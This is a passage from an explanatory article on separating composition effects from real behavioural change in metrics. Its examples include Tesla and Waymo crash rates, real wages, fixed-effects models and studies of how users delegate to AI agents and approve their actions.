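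But drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated that freeways made up 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of the other miles. In a national study of American drivers, freeways made up 28% of miles, and drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads. Tesla didn't publish separate rates by road type, so Goodall assumed the same ratio for its cars and recalculated both rates for the national mix of roads.

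| Crashes per 100 million miles, January–March 2021 | Published by Tesla | Adjusted for road type |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Active safety features only | 48.8 | 49.5 |

Adjusting for the mix of roads reduced Autopilot's advantage across all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%, so most of the apparent benefit had come from where it was used. In two of the quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

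Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners were mostly between 40 and 74, and drivers of those ages crash less than the youngest and oldest drivers. Giving Tesla the age mix of all licensed American drivers raised its crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment affects comparisons with other cars but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall used the same ages for both, taken from one survey of Tesla owners.

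The 10% figure is uncertain because the road mix came from a study of only 25 Teslas, many of them driven around Boston, and the result depends on the borrowed crash ratio. If crashes had been 1.5 times as common off freeways, Autopilot's advantage would have been about 26%. At 2.5 times, Autopilot would have been about 5% worse. Goodall's adjustment therefore shows that the 43% was misleading, but not that Autopilot made driving safer. The result is also historical, since Tesla later changed its categories and revised its past reports, as Goodall (2023) describes in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*.

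### Waymo's driverless taxis

Adjustment has the opposite effect for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Its cars spend more of their time than ordinary drivers do in dense areas where people crash often, so comparing them with the average driver understates how safely they drive.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo researchers, divided three counties into squares of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. It then averaged those rates, weighting each square by Waymo's miles there. The result is the crash rate we would expect of human drivers if they drove where Waymo drives.

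| Police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers | Unadjusted | Adjusted to Waymo's locations |
|---|---:|---:|
| San Francisco | 5.86 | 8.08 |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix) | 4.31 | 4.91 |

Waymo's limited coverage partly forced the choice of standard. Waymo drove in only part of Maricopa and Los Angeles counties and had no crash rate for the rest, so nobody could calculate how it would perform on the average driver's mix of roads. Similarly, the example platform had no earlier rate for refunds.

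The adjusted benchmark started below the unadjusted one because Waymo's first San Francisco miles were mostly in the Sunset, where people crash less than in the rest of the city. As the service spread to the busy north-east, the adjusted benchmark rose well above the unadjusted one. Waymo's raw crash rate could therefore have risen during the expansion even if its driving got no worse, just as the example platform's share rose when a messaging customer arrived.

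Chen and colleagues warn that large squares hide differences between the streets inside them, which tends to pull the adjusted benchmark back towards the unadjusted one. Waymo also drove a larger share of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am than all drivers did (40.5% compared with 24.1%). Adjusting for time of day alone raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 7%, but Chen and colleagues lacked the data to adjust for place and time together.

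Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later matched human benchmarks to the times and days of 127 million miles of Waymo driving up to September 2025. This raised the benchmarks by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71, depending on the type of crash. Against the adjusted benchmark, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%. To prepare for a change in the kind of road, Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) also calculated separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets. The difference between these road types had distorted the Autopilot figures.

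Waymo publishes a running comparison on its website, a large example of indirect standardisation. The benchmarks account for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury, through June 2026.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
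| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |
| **All** | **271.3** | **3.77** | **1,024** | **183** |

There were 82% fewer crashes than expected (a ratio of 0.18). San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes but less than a third of the miles. A single benchmark for all five cities would therefore become inaccurate whenever the split of Waymo's miles among them changed.

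Waymo produces these figures itself, but independent research also finds a large benefit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same locations, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS mentions no adjustment for where within each city the cars drove. If it made none, applying the multiplier of 1.38 that Chen and colleagues found for San Francisco would raise the 35% reduction to about 53%. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other driverless company, because only Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive.

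## Compare the same users over time

A fixed-mix share corrects only for the categories an analyst has recorded. Two people who do the same kind of work may still differ in unrecorded ways, such as how closely they read a draft before letting the agent send it. If less careful people join a platform, the irreversible rate in every task category can rise even though no individual has changed. An analyst can avoid this by comparing each user only with their own earlier behavior.

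### Wages over the business cycle

Economists changed their minds about how wages respond to recessions after following the same people over time. In national averages, real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) had seemed to barely respond. In 1982, Geary and Kennan found no clear link between real wages and employment in 12 countries. But in 1985, Bils used data on individuals and found that real wages fell by 1.5% to 2% when the unemployment rate rose by one percentage point. Barsky and Solon quote both findings in *Real Wages over the Business Cycle*.

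*Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages* (Solon, Barsky and Parker, 1994) attributed the discrepancy to a composition effect. Low-paid workers lose more of their hours in a recession, so they count for less in the average wage. Suppose five people earn $30 an hour and five earn $10, for an average of $20. In a recession, everyone's wage falls by 2% and one low-paid worker loses their job. The average for the remaining nine is $20.69, more than 3% higher, even though each of them took a pay cut.

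Solon and colleagues used a survey that interviews the same Americans year after year. These are their estimates for about 1967 to 1987.

| Measure of real wages | Change in wage growth when unemployment rises by one point |
|---|---:|
| Official average hourly earnings | −0.60 points |
| The same men over time | −1.40 points |
| The same women over time | −0.53 points |
| Men and women combined, weighted by earnings | −1.16 points |

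The difference between −1.16 and −0.60 is their estimate of the composition effect, which hid about half of the response. In 1975, for example, unemployment jumped from 5.6% to 8.5%, and the men's wage growth fell by about five percentage points from the year before, while growth in an official average wage rose by almost one point. In a 1992 version of the paper, Solon and colleagues report that men's wages responded strongly even among those who stayed with the same employer, so job changes can't be the whole explanation. They concluded that economists might not need the theories developed to explain why wages hardly moved.

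Cline, Rich and Tracy (2026), in *How Important are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?*, reach the same basic finding but dispute the explanation. In data from 1984 to 2022, individuals' wage growth responded more strongly to unemployment (−0.60) than growth in average hourly earnings did (−0.36). They attribute 95% of the gap to how the two measures weight people who kept working, and almost none to workers who entered or left employment. Growth in average hourly earnings depends most on high earners, whose wages respond little to unemployment, while the measure of individuals' wage growth counts everyone equally.

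That result depends on how Cline and colleagues measured the business cycle. They used the gap between unemployment and its estimated natural rate. When they instead used the yearly change in this gap, which is close to Solon and colleagues' measure, composition explained the entire difference. They give good reasons for preferring the gap itself, but their estimates of the composition effect are imprecise under both measures, so its size remains uncertain.

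Restricting the data to the same users of an AI agent over time excludes people who join or leave, but it may also change how much weight each remaining user has in the metric.

### A constant for each user

The standard method is a regression with user fixed effects, which gives each user a separate constant:

outcome for user *i* at time *t* = user constant + period effect + controls + error

Here the outcome is the user's irreversible-action share. The user constant captures everything about the user that stays the same, such as a cautious temperament. The period effect is the change that users have in common between the two dates. Controls are recorded characteristics that can vary over time, such as the task category, and the error is whatever remains, including luck. In symbols, the model is:

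*yᵢₜ* = *aᵢ* + *dₜ* + *bxᵢₜ* + *eᵢₜ*

Subtracting each user's own average from both sides removes *aᵢ*, because a constant equals its own average. The following invented example has two users who take the same number of actions in each period.

| User | Share before | Share after | User's average | Before − average | After − average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mia | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
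| Omar | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.9% | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Omar's share is five points higher than Mia's in both periods, but the last two columns are identical. The estimated period effect is −0.2 points.

Suppose Lee joins in the second period with a share of 10%. The average over users rises from 3.5% to 5.5%. But Lee's own average is also 10%, so subtracting it from Lee's share leaves zero, and the period effect is still −0.2.

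### The example platform's existing users

We can apply this model to the example platform by treating each of the existing users' 2,000,000 actions as one observation, with a value of 1 if it was irreversible and 0 if it wasn't. We assume that all existing users have the same task mix and the same rates.

| Calculation for existing users | Change after launch |
|---|---:|
| User constants, no task controls | −0.01 points |
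| User constants and task category | −0.21 points |
| Fixed-mix share with the pre-launch mix | −0.19 points |

The −0.01 is the change in the average risk of the same users' actions, including the effect of the tasks they chose. The −0.21 is the change on a given type of task. The users' move to customer messaging almost cancelled out this drop. The regression estimates that messaging actions are 3.97 percentage points more likely to be irreversible than coding actions. Messaging's share of all actions grew by 5 percentage points, so the move added 5% × 3.97 = 0.20 points, and subtracting this from −0.01 gives −0.21.

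If users moved to messaging because of the safeguard, the task-controlled figure leaves out part of their response to it, as explained earlier in the discussion of mediators. Analysts should therefore report both regressions.

The −0.21 differs slightly from the −0.19 of the fixed-mix share because the two calculations weight the categories differently. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024) explain in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* that an ordinary regression weights each category by its size × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of the category's actions that took place after the launch. This weight equals earlier actions × later actions ÷ total actions. Relative to their size, categories whose actions are split evenly between the two periods get the most weight.

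| Task category | Earlier × later ÷ total | Weight | Change in rate | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 437,143 | 87.9% | −0.1 points | −0.088 |
| Customer messaging | 60,000 | 12.1% | −1.0 point | −0.121 |
| **All** | **497,143** | **100%** | | **−0.209** |

Messaging has a weight of 12.1% in the regression and 10% in the pre-launch mix. The difference is small here, but it can be large for a new kind of work. If messaging had grown from 1,000 actions to 150,000, it would make up 15% of later actions but have a weight of only 0.2%, so a change in how people handle messages would barely affect the regression's estimate.

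The weights also depend on how much data each period contains. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) illustrates a result by Słoczyński with job advertisements. Only 13% of the advertisements were for remote jobs, but a regression put 81% of its weight on the effect of remote work in those jobs. On an agent platform, the period with fewer actions influences the weights more. If existing users had taken ten times as many actions after the launch, with the same post-launch mix and rates, the estimate would have been −0.193, close to the result with the pre-launch mix.

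Hazlett and Shinkre trace the problem to the assumption that the change is the same in every category. They recommend letting it differ, which in this example means estimating separate changes for coding (−0.1 points) and messaging (−1.0 points). The analyst can then choose how to weight the categories. The average change is −0.19 points with the pre-launch mix and −0.235 with the existing users' later mix.

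This regression should exclude the new customer. The customer has no earlier actions, but its later ones would still affect the estimated difference between messaging and coding. Including it would reduce that difference from 3.97 to 3.78 points and change the task-controlled estimate from −0.21 to −0.20.

### Rare yes-or-no outcomes

Ordinary linear regression can predict impossible values for a yes-or-no outcome, such as a −0.1% chance that a cautious user's next action will be irreversible. A logit model avoids this by working with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. But including a separate constant for each user in a logit model creates the incidental-parameters problem.

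Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, consider measuring many quantities twice each with the same instrument to estimate how much its readings vary. The true quantities are unknown, so the standard maximum-likelihood method replaces each one with the average of its two readings. That average always lies midway between them, which makes the readings look less variable than they are. The estimated variance tends towards half the true variance, or (*n* − 1)/*n* of it with *n* readings per quantity. Measuring more quantities doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown.

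Giving each user a constant causes a similar bias in an ordinary logit model. Suppose each user takes one action before a launch and one after it. For 40 users only the earlier action is irreversible, and for 32 only the later one is. The model would estimate an odds ratio of 0.64, a 36% fall in the odds that an action is irreversible. The correct ratio is 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80, a 20% fall.

*Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* (Chamberlain, 1980) proposed conditional logit, which gives the correct estimate. Given how many of a user's actions were irreversible, it estimates the probability that it was those particular actions. If exactly one of a user's two actions was irreversible, it could have been the first or the second. The user's general carelessness affects both possibilities equally, so the constant that represents it cancels out.

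Conditional logit gets no information from users who have no irreversible actions, because they have no such action to place in either period. This loses a lot of data when the outcome is rare. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance that a user with 50 independent actions has no irreversible one is 0.992⁵⁰, or 67%, so about two-thirds of such users would drop out. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (Beck, 2018) mentions a study of international disputes that lost 93% of its data this way.

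A linear regression keeps these users and counts them as having no change. In a study of Swiss citizenship applications that Beck re-examined, applicants from the former Yugoslavia were about 30 percentage points more likely to be rejected. Leaving out municipalities with no variation in outcomes raised the estimate to 36 points. Beck notes that researchers can defend either figure, as long as they understand the difference.

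It's better to include users with no irreversible actions when calculating the average change in an agent platform's share of irreversible actions. Most of them probably had none by chance, since a user who takes 50 actions at a 0.8% rate can expect only 0.4 irreversible ones. Suppose all users were equally active, the average share fell by 0.2 percentage points, and two-thirds of users had no irreversible actions in either period. Leaving those users out would make the fall look like 0.6 points.

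The incidental-parameters problem becomes less serious when each user has more data. Beck cites simulations in which the bias in ordinary logit was 100% with two observations per group but small with more than 16. Conditional logit was still more accurate in Beck's own simulations with 50 groups of 20 observations, where the typical error of ordinary logit was 21% larger than that of conditional logit. The outcome occurred about half the time in those simulations, so an analyst shouldn't assume that 20 actions per user are enough for an outcome that occurs less than 1% of the time.

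Conditional logit can also be hard to compute for very active users. If 10 of a user's 1,000 actions are irreversible, those 10 can be arranged among the 1,000 in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways. D'Haultfœuille and Iaria (2019) propose using a random sample of the possible arrangements.

Often the simplest solution is to count each user's irreversible actions in each period and fit a Poisson model:

expected irreversible actions = number of actions × *e*^(user constant + period effect + controls)

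The number of actions is the exposure term. Without it, someone who doubled their use of the agent would appear to have become twice as risky. Including a constant for each user doesn't cause the incidental-parameters problem in a Poisson model, but users with no irreversible actions still provide no information about the change. The three models give these results for the example platform's existing users.

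| Model with task controls | Estimated change | Users with no irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Share falls by 0.21 points | Count as no change |
| Conditional logit | Odds fall by about a fifth | Drop out |
| Poisson | Rate falls by a fifth | Drop out |

The Poisson estimate of the ratio of the new rate to the old rate is exactly 0.80 because the rates in both categories fell by 20%. Without task controls, the ratio is 9,400 ÷ 9,500 = 0.99. A good default is to report both the linear estimate, which shows the change in percentage points, and the Poisson estimate, which is often more stable when some tasks are much riskier than others.

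### Whom the estimate describes

The regression describes users active in both periods and gives the most weight to those who were very active in both. In a linear regression without controls, run on individual actions, a user's weight is again their earlier actions × later actions ÷ total actions.

| User | Actions before | Actions after | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heavy user | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
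| Nearly stopped | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light user | 20 | 20 | 10 |

In the weighted average, the heavy user counts 50 times as much as the light one. If the heavy user's share fell by 0.1 points and the light user's rose by 1 point, the weighted average change would be −0.08 points, but the simple average change would be +0.45 points. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that researchers use both unweighted regressions and ones that weight groups by population.

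The analyst can weight users equally by running the regression on one share per user in each period. This suits questions about a typical person. As in the wage data, a large difference between the two results means that heavy and light users changed in different ways.

User constants also remove the effect of existing users becoming more or less active relative to one another. So on a real platform, where users differ, the regression without task controls usually won't match the change in existing users' pooled share. The two match on the example platform only because we assumed all its users are alike.

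### Constants for customers or for each user's tasks

Sometimes the customer is a better unit than the individual, because an employer may set the approval rules for all its staff or several people may share a login. Staff turnover is another reason to use the customer. If a help desk replaces four of its ten employees, user constants cover only the six who stayed, while a customer constant covers the whole help desk. But a customer constant can't distinguish existing employees who became careless from new employees who are careless.

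The analyst can also fit a separate constant for each combination of user and task, so that Mia's messaging is compared only with her own earlier messaging. This solves the earlier problem, in which careful people begin delegating messages and lower the overall messaging rate although nobody's level of care has changed. Their new messages have no earlier counterpart and drop out of the comparison, so the estimated change is zero.

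These constants are best for studying how people handle work they already delegated. They are a poor choice for detecting risk compensation in general, because they leave out tasks that a safeguard may have encouraged people to start delegating.

### Standard errors

Actions by the same customer aren't independent, so the analyst should usually cluster the standard errors by customer, which allows the errors within each customer to be correlated. This holds even when the model has a constant for each user, because those constants don't account for the effects of events that touch a whole team, such as a new manager or a busy week.

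Suppose the example platform's existing users belong to 99 equally active customers, and the changes in their shares have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the average change is then 0.5 ÷ √99 = 0.05 points. Treating the actions as independent would give a standard error of 0.014 points. With a standard error of 0.05, the estimate of −0.01 is compatible with changes ranging from a fall of 0.11 points to a rise of 0.09.

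Clustered standard errors are unreliable if there are only a few customers or one customer dominates the data. In that case, it's more informative to show each customer's change separately. If a safeguard reached everyone on the same day, even a very small standard error would be evidence only that users changed, not that the safeguard caused the change.

### What user constants do not remove

A user constant removes only the differences between users that stay the same over time. If Mia moves from engineering to customer support, her irreversible-action share may rise because of her new job. Task controls remove some of this effect, but her new messages may also be riskier than her old ones. Connecting a new tool, such as an email account, can also raise her share. The analyst can repeat the regression without users who changed jobs or connected tools, but this also excludes users who connected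 a tool because the safeguard made them feel protected.

Better models affect many users at once. If a new model arrives in the same week as the safeguard, the period effect combines the two. Following the same users doesn't separate their effects unless some users kept the old model or received the safeguard at another time.

An account's actions may also not all come from one person. Suppose someone takes 200 actions a month by hand, two of them irreversible. They then set up a script that uses the same account to take another 800 actions, 40 of them irreversible. The account's share of irreversible actions rises from 1% to 4.2%, although the person handles their own work as before. Analysts should separate automated actions from those in which a person took part, and look for signs that an account is shared, such as activity around the clock.

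Errors in AI-generated labels are harder to notice. An analyst might use a classifier to identify unattended sessions and then test whether the same users take more irreversible actions in them. User constants would remove the classifier's errors only if those errors affected all of a user's sessions in the same way. In Farahat's data on 35,618 job advertisements, an AI model missed 55% of remote jobs, and the ones it missed tended to be better paid, so the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs was about 9% instead of 15%. Checking only the advertisements the model labelled remote would not have revealed the problem, because those labels were mostly right. Farahat recommends having readers check samples from both labelled groups without seeing the outcome.

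### Users who leave

Users who leave before the second period also drop out of the comparison. This doesn't bias the result if they would have changed by the same amount as everyone else. For example, user constants would have removed the misleading rise in posts per Reddit user, because the people who left had posted less from the beginning.

The estimate is biased if people leave because of how their own behaviour changed. Suppose a platform has 100 equally active users, each with a share of 1%. After a launch, 50 of them become careless and their share doubles to 2%, so the true average change is +0.5 points. But 30 of the careless users have an agent send something embarrassing, and they cancel before the second period begins. Among the 70 who remain, 20 have a share one point higher and 50 have the same share as before, so the estimated average change is +0.29 points.

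The analyst can't know what the leavers would have done, but can calculate a range. If each of the 30 would have changed by between zero and one point, the average for all 100 users lies between +0.2 and +0.5. Using weekly data instead of two long periods also helps, because it shows some of the leavers' behaviour after the launch. If their shares were rising before they left, the estimate for the remaining users is probably too low.

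Some users who seem to have left have only changed identifiers. The survey that Cline and colleagues used follows people who move house, but the Current Population Survey, another source of US wage data, does not. An AI company can similarly lose track of users who switch from a personal account to their employer's.

### Sign-up date, tenure and calendar date

Users gain experience while the product and the world around them change, and these effects are hard to separate. In this invented example, each row follows the users who signed up in one month.

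| Sign-up month | Share in January | Share in February | Share in March |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| February | – | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| March | – | – | 1.0% |

Each month of experience may raise a user's share by 0.1 points. Alternatively, experience may have no effect, while everyone's share rises by 0.1 points each calendar month and each new group of users is 0.1 points more careful than the last. Both explanations fit every number in the table.

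More data of the same kind can't settle the matter, because the three variables are linked by an exact formula:

tenure = calendar date − sign-up date

A regression with a constant for each user can't separate a straight-line trend in experience from a straight-line trend over time, because every user gains one month of tenure per calendar month. We can add any amount to the monthly effect of tenure and leave every prediction unchanged by subtracting that amount from the effect of calendar date and adding it to the effect of sign-up date, which the user constants absorb. Reddit users wrote longer comments in later years, and either trend could explain the increase.

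Analysts can identify departures from a straight line. If the share jumps by 0.3 points in the week of a launch among both new and experienced users, a gradual increase in experience is an unlikely cause. If the share rises quickly in each group's first month and then levels off, regardless of when the group joined, experience is the more likely explanation.

To estimate the trends themselves, the analyst has to add an assumption, such as that experience stops mattering after six months. Changes among users who have been on the platform for longer than that would then show the effect of calendar time. The analyst could also measure experience in completed sessions, since two people who signed up on the same day may have completed 10 and 200. But people may start using an agent more often because their work has changed, so this measure can again confuse a change in tasks with the effect of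 experience.

### Safeguards that arrive at different times

Releasing a safeguard to different customers in different months makes it easier to separate its effect from calendar changes. The usual regression for such a release includes a constant for each user, an effect for each period and an indicator for having the safeguard. However, its estimate can be negative even if the true effect is positive in every group and period, as de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018) show in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*.

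Suppose a safeguard makes users more careless as they come to trust it, raising their irreversible-action share by 0.1 points in the first month and 0.6 points in the second. One group of customers receives the safeguard in February and an equally large group receives it in March, and nothing else changes.

| Group | January | February | March |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Receives the safeguard in February | 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
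| Receives the safeguard in March | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

The regression estimates an effect of −0.15 points, as if the safeguard had made people more careful. It does so because it partly uses the first group as a comparison for the second. In March, the first group's share rises by 0.5 points and the second group's by only 0.1, so the second group appears to have improved after receiving the safeguard.

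The analyst can avoid this by comparing customers who have just received the safeguard only with customers who don't have it yet. In February, that comparison gives the correct first-month effect of +0.1 points. By March no customers are left to compare with, so a company that wants to measure the second-month effect has to withhold the safeguard from some customers for longer.

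## Compare the result with studies of AI users

On the example platform, the share of irreversible actions barely changed among existing users, and a new customer accounts for nearly all of the overall rise. Published studies can help an analyst judge whether that pattern is plausible elsewhere, but many can't separate changes in users and tasks from changes in care. For example, Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% to 70.2% between December 2025 and May 2026, but each figure covers whoever was active that month. A few studies follow the same people over time, and their results differ.

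### Stable habits on Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured both kinds of change in the use of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To see how overall use changed, they sampled about 1,000 conversations a day. To see how individuals changed, they collected all the conversations of 11,905 users, including about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and compared the last quarter of each person's active days with the first.

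| Measure | All conversations, April to September | The same users, first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|
| Length of users' sentences | Rose about 1.5-fold | Rose 6–10% |
| Messages per conversation | Rose about 1.5-fold | Fell among people active on 11–25 days |
| Text generation | Rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks | Rose among people active on 26 or more days |
| Website navigation | Fell from 5.3% to 1.7% of tasks | Fell among people active on 11 or more days |

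People active on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they used Copilot for. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that population-level changes were about three times as large as changes within users. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users wrote longer sentences and brought more complex tasks even in their early conversations, so they hadn't simply learned to do so through practice.

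The population's habits changed mainly because later users were different from earlier ones. Among people active on only one to four days, those who joined later in the period already had the habits that the whole population was moving towards.

The sample's design may also have enlarged the population trend. Hicke and Tomlinson left out anyone who had used Copilot between January and March, to observe people from their first conversation. Nearly everyone in the data was therefore a newcomer in early April, but by September the data had accumulated heavy users who had joined in the spring. Some of the rise in sentence length would have occurred even if September's newcomers had been just like April's.

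The evidence for stable habits is strong but has limits. Someone who joined in August had at most two months to change, while the population had six. Copilot recognised people by their logins and cookies, so a person who cleared their cookies could be counted as a newcomer, and any new habits of theirs would be counted as a newcomer's. Averages can also hide individuals who change in opposite directions. Copilot in 2024 was a chatbot and had no approval settings like those of an agent.

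Two other studies support the general finding. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people form their ways of phrasing requests to a chatbot within their first three to five conversations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 1,712 people who used an online practice platform both before and after the release of ChatGPT. These established users didn't move towards the practice patterns that the paper associates with AI. The shift towards those patterns came mostly from people who joined later.

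Habits may be less stable when people adopt a new kind of tool. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) compares developers before and after they began using Claude Code. They used an average of 0.90 programming languages a month before, and about 1.2 more afterwards. Part of the increase could be selection, since a developer may adopt an agent because a new project requires an unfamiliar language. The study also dates adoption by a code change made with Claude Code, and that change itself adds a language to the month's count. Still, the increase is a reason not to assume that people will keep to their old tasks after getting an agent.

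### Experience and approval in Claude Code

The most relevant figures on delegation are the Claude Code rates mentioned earlier, from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. With experience, full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions to over 40%, and interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust.

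However, the mix of people changes along these curves. They pool the interactive sessions of everyone who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026. To complete 750 sessions in those five months, someone had to average about five a day. The right end of each curve therefore includes only extremely heavy users, while the left end also includes people who tried Claude Code a few times and gave up.

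Selective survival of this kind can double the approval rate without anyone changing, as in this invented example.

| Type of user | Sessions with full automatic approval | Users at the start | Users who reach 750 sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permissive | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Cautious | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| **All users** | | **100** | **20** |
| **Average approval rate** | | **20%** | **40%** |

Selection could also hide learning, if people who had become more permissive had accidents and quit.

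Claude Code required manual approval by default during this period, so anyone who used full automatic approval had switched to it at some point, but they could have done so in their first session or their five-hundredth. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at one company began by approving every edit and command, then gradually switched to an autonomous mode as they gained confidence. This is a team's observation of its own colleagues, so it shows that learning happens but not how much of Anthropic's curve learning explains.

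Anthropic could test whether selection explains the rise by checking how often the people who later reached 750 sessions used full automatic approval in their first 50. A rate of about 40% would mean that it does, while a rate of 20% would mean that those users changed. A similar comparison on Bing Copilot showed that heavy users had been different from the beginning. Selection is therefore a serious possibility here, although changing an approval setting is much easier than changing how one writes.

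The interruption curve has the same problem and some others. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who approve automatically have no permission prompts to refuse, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. The interruption rate could therefore rise with automatic approval even if people were no more attentive.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers raises a similar question over a much shorter period. Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them.

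Newer data won't extend the February curve, because auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. A new user can now have automatic approval without deciding to trust the agent, while an experienced user may have kept manual approval. A curve drawn from newer data could even slope downwards.

### Tenure and success on Claude.ai

Anthropic's *Learning curves* report tests whether people get better results with experience. Its data cover February 5 to 12, 2026, and a Claude model judged whether each conversation succeeded. Its regression compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

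| What the regression holds constant | Advantage of longer-standing users |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | About 5 points |
| Task and cluster of similar requests | About 3 points |
| Task, request cluster, model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

Task differences therefore seem to explain some, but not most, of the advantage. Anthropic considers learning a plausible explanation for the rest.

The task constants make the regression compare people making the same narrow kind of request, such as valuing a company. This accounts for some kinds of request being harder than others, but not for differences between the people who make them. Suppose a financial analyst signed up early and succeeded in 73% of valuation requests from the first day, while a student signed up later and succeeded in 70%. The regression would show a three-point advantage for the analyst even though neither had improved.

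Anthropic couldn't solve this by adding a constant for each user to the same data. Almost everyone in a one-week sample stays on the same side of the six-month cutoff, so the constants would absorb the whole effect of tenure. Anthropic would need conversations from the same accounts at different times, and would still have to account for people who had left. As Anthropic acknowledges, the sample contains nobody who signed up a year earlier and stopped using Claude, perhaps because it rarely helped them.

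The report also contains a sign that differences between people matter a lot. For each additional year since sign-up, users' prompts require almost one more year of schooling to understand. If people learned at that rate, the schooling level of prompts from those who stayed from November to February would have risen by about a quarter of a year. Yet the platform's average fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. The arrival of more casual users, which Anthropic describes, could easily outweigh any learning.

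Experience also appears to have opposite effects on delegation in Anthropic's Claude.ai and Claude Code. Longer-term Claude.ai users hand over whole tasks less often than newer ones, while Claude Code users with more sessions auto-approve actions more often. The measures differ, so both patterns could reflect learning. But they could also arise if the Claude.ai users who most liked to delegate switched to Claude Code. Tracking accounts across both products would show whether those users switched.

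Clustering by user, another common adjustment, doesn't solve the problem either. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that each step up a five-level expertise scale was associated with 9% more agent actions per prompt. The study controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, and clustered the standard errors by user. Clustering changes the margin of error but not the 9% estimate, which may still partly reflect stable differences between people.

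### Differences between developers

If stable differences between people are large, adjusting a delegation metric for tasks alone could miss most of what matters. The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues gives a rough idea of their size. In August and September 2026, developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Wu and colleagues then split each rating into four parts:

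rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

| Source of variation | Share of the variance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Differences between developers | 27.6% | 22.7–32.7% |
| Differences between activities | 2.1% | 0.4–4.8% |
| Remainder | 70.3% | – |

A second model, which didn't assume equal steps between the ratings, gave almost the same split (29% and 2%). Autonomy did differ somewhat between activities. For example, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing, compared with 34% in planning. But even in testing, 12% kept the agent under close supervision.

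A typical difference between developers is about 3.6 times as large as a typical difference between activities (the square root of 27.6 ÷ 2.1). If half of a company's users were replaced by people one standard deviation more permissive, average autonomy would rise about 3.6 times as much as if half of the work moved to an activity one standard deviation more permissive. A fixed-mix share would correct for the change in activities but not for the much larger effect of the new users.

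Analysts still need to account for tasks. Wu and colleagues used broad categories of activity, and "testing" could mean running a quick check on a laptop or trying out a change on a live system. Narrower categories would probably explain more than 2.1%. All 11 activities were part of software development, so tasks matter more on a platform that also handles customer messaging.

The 27.6% may overstate real differences in behaviour because it comes from self-reports. If two developers supervise an agent in the same way, one may rate it a 2 and the other a 4, and the model would count this as a difference between developers. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether a developer's tendency lasts, and a user constant removes only lasting differences.

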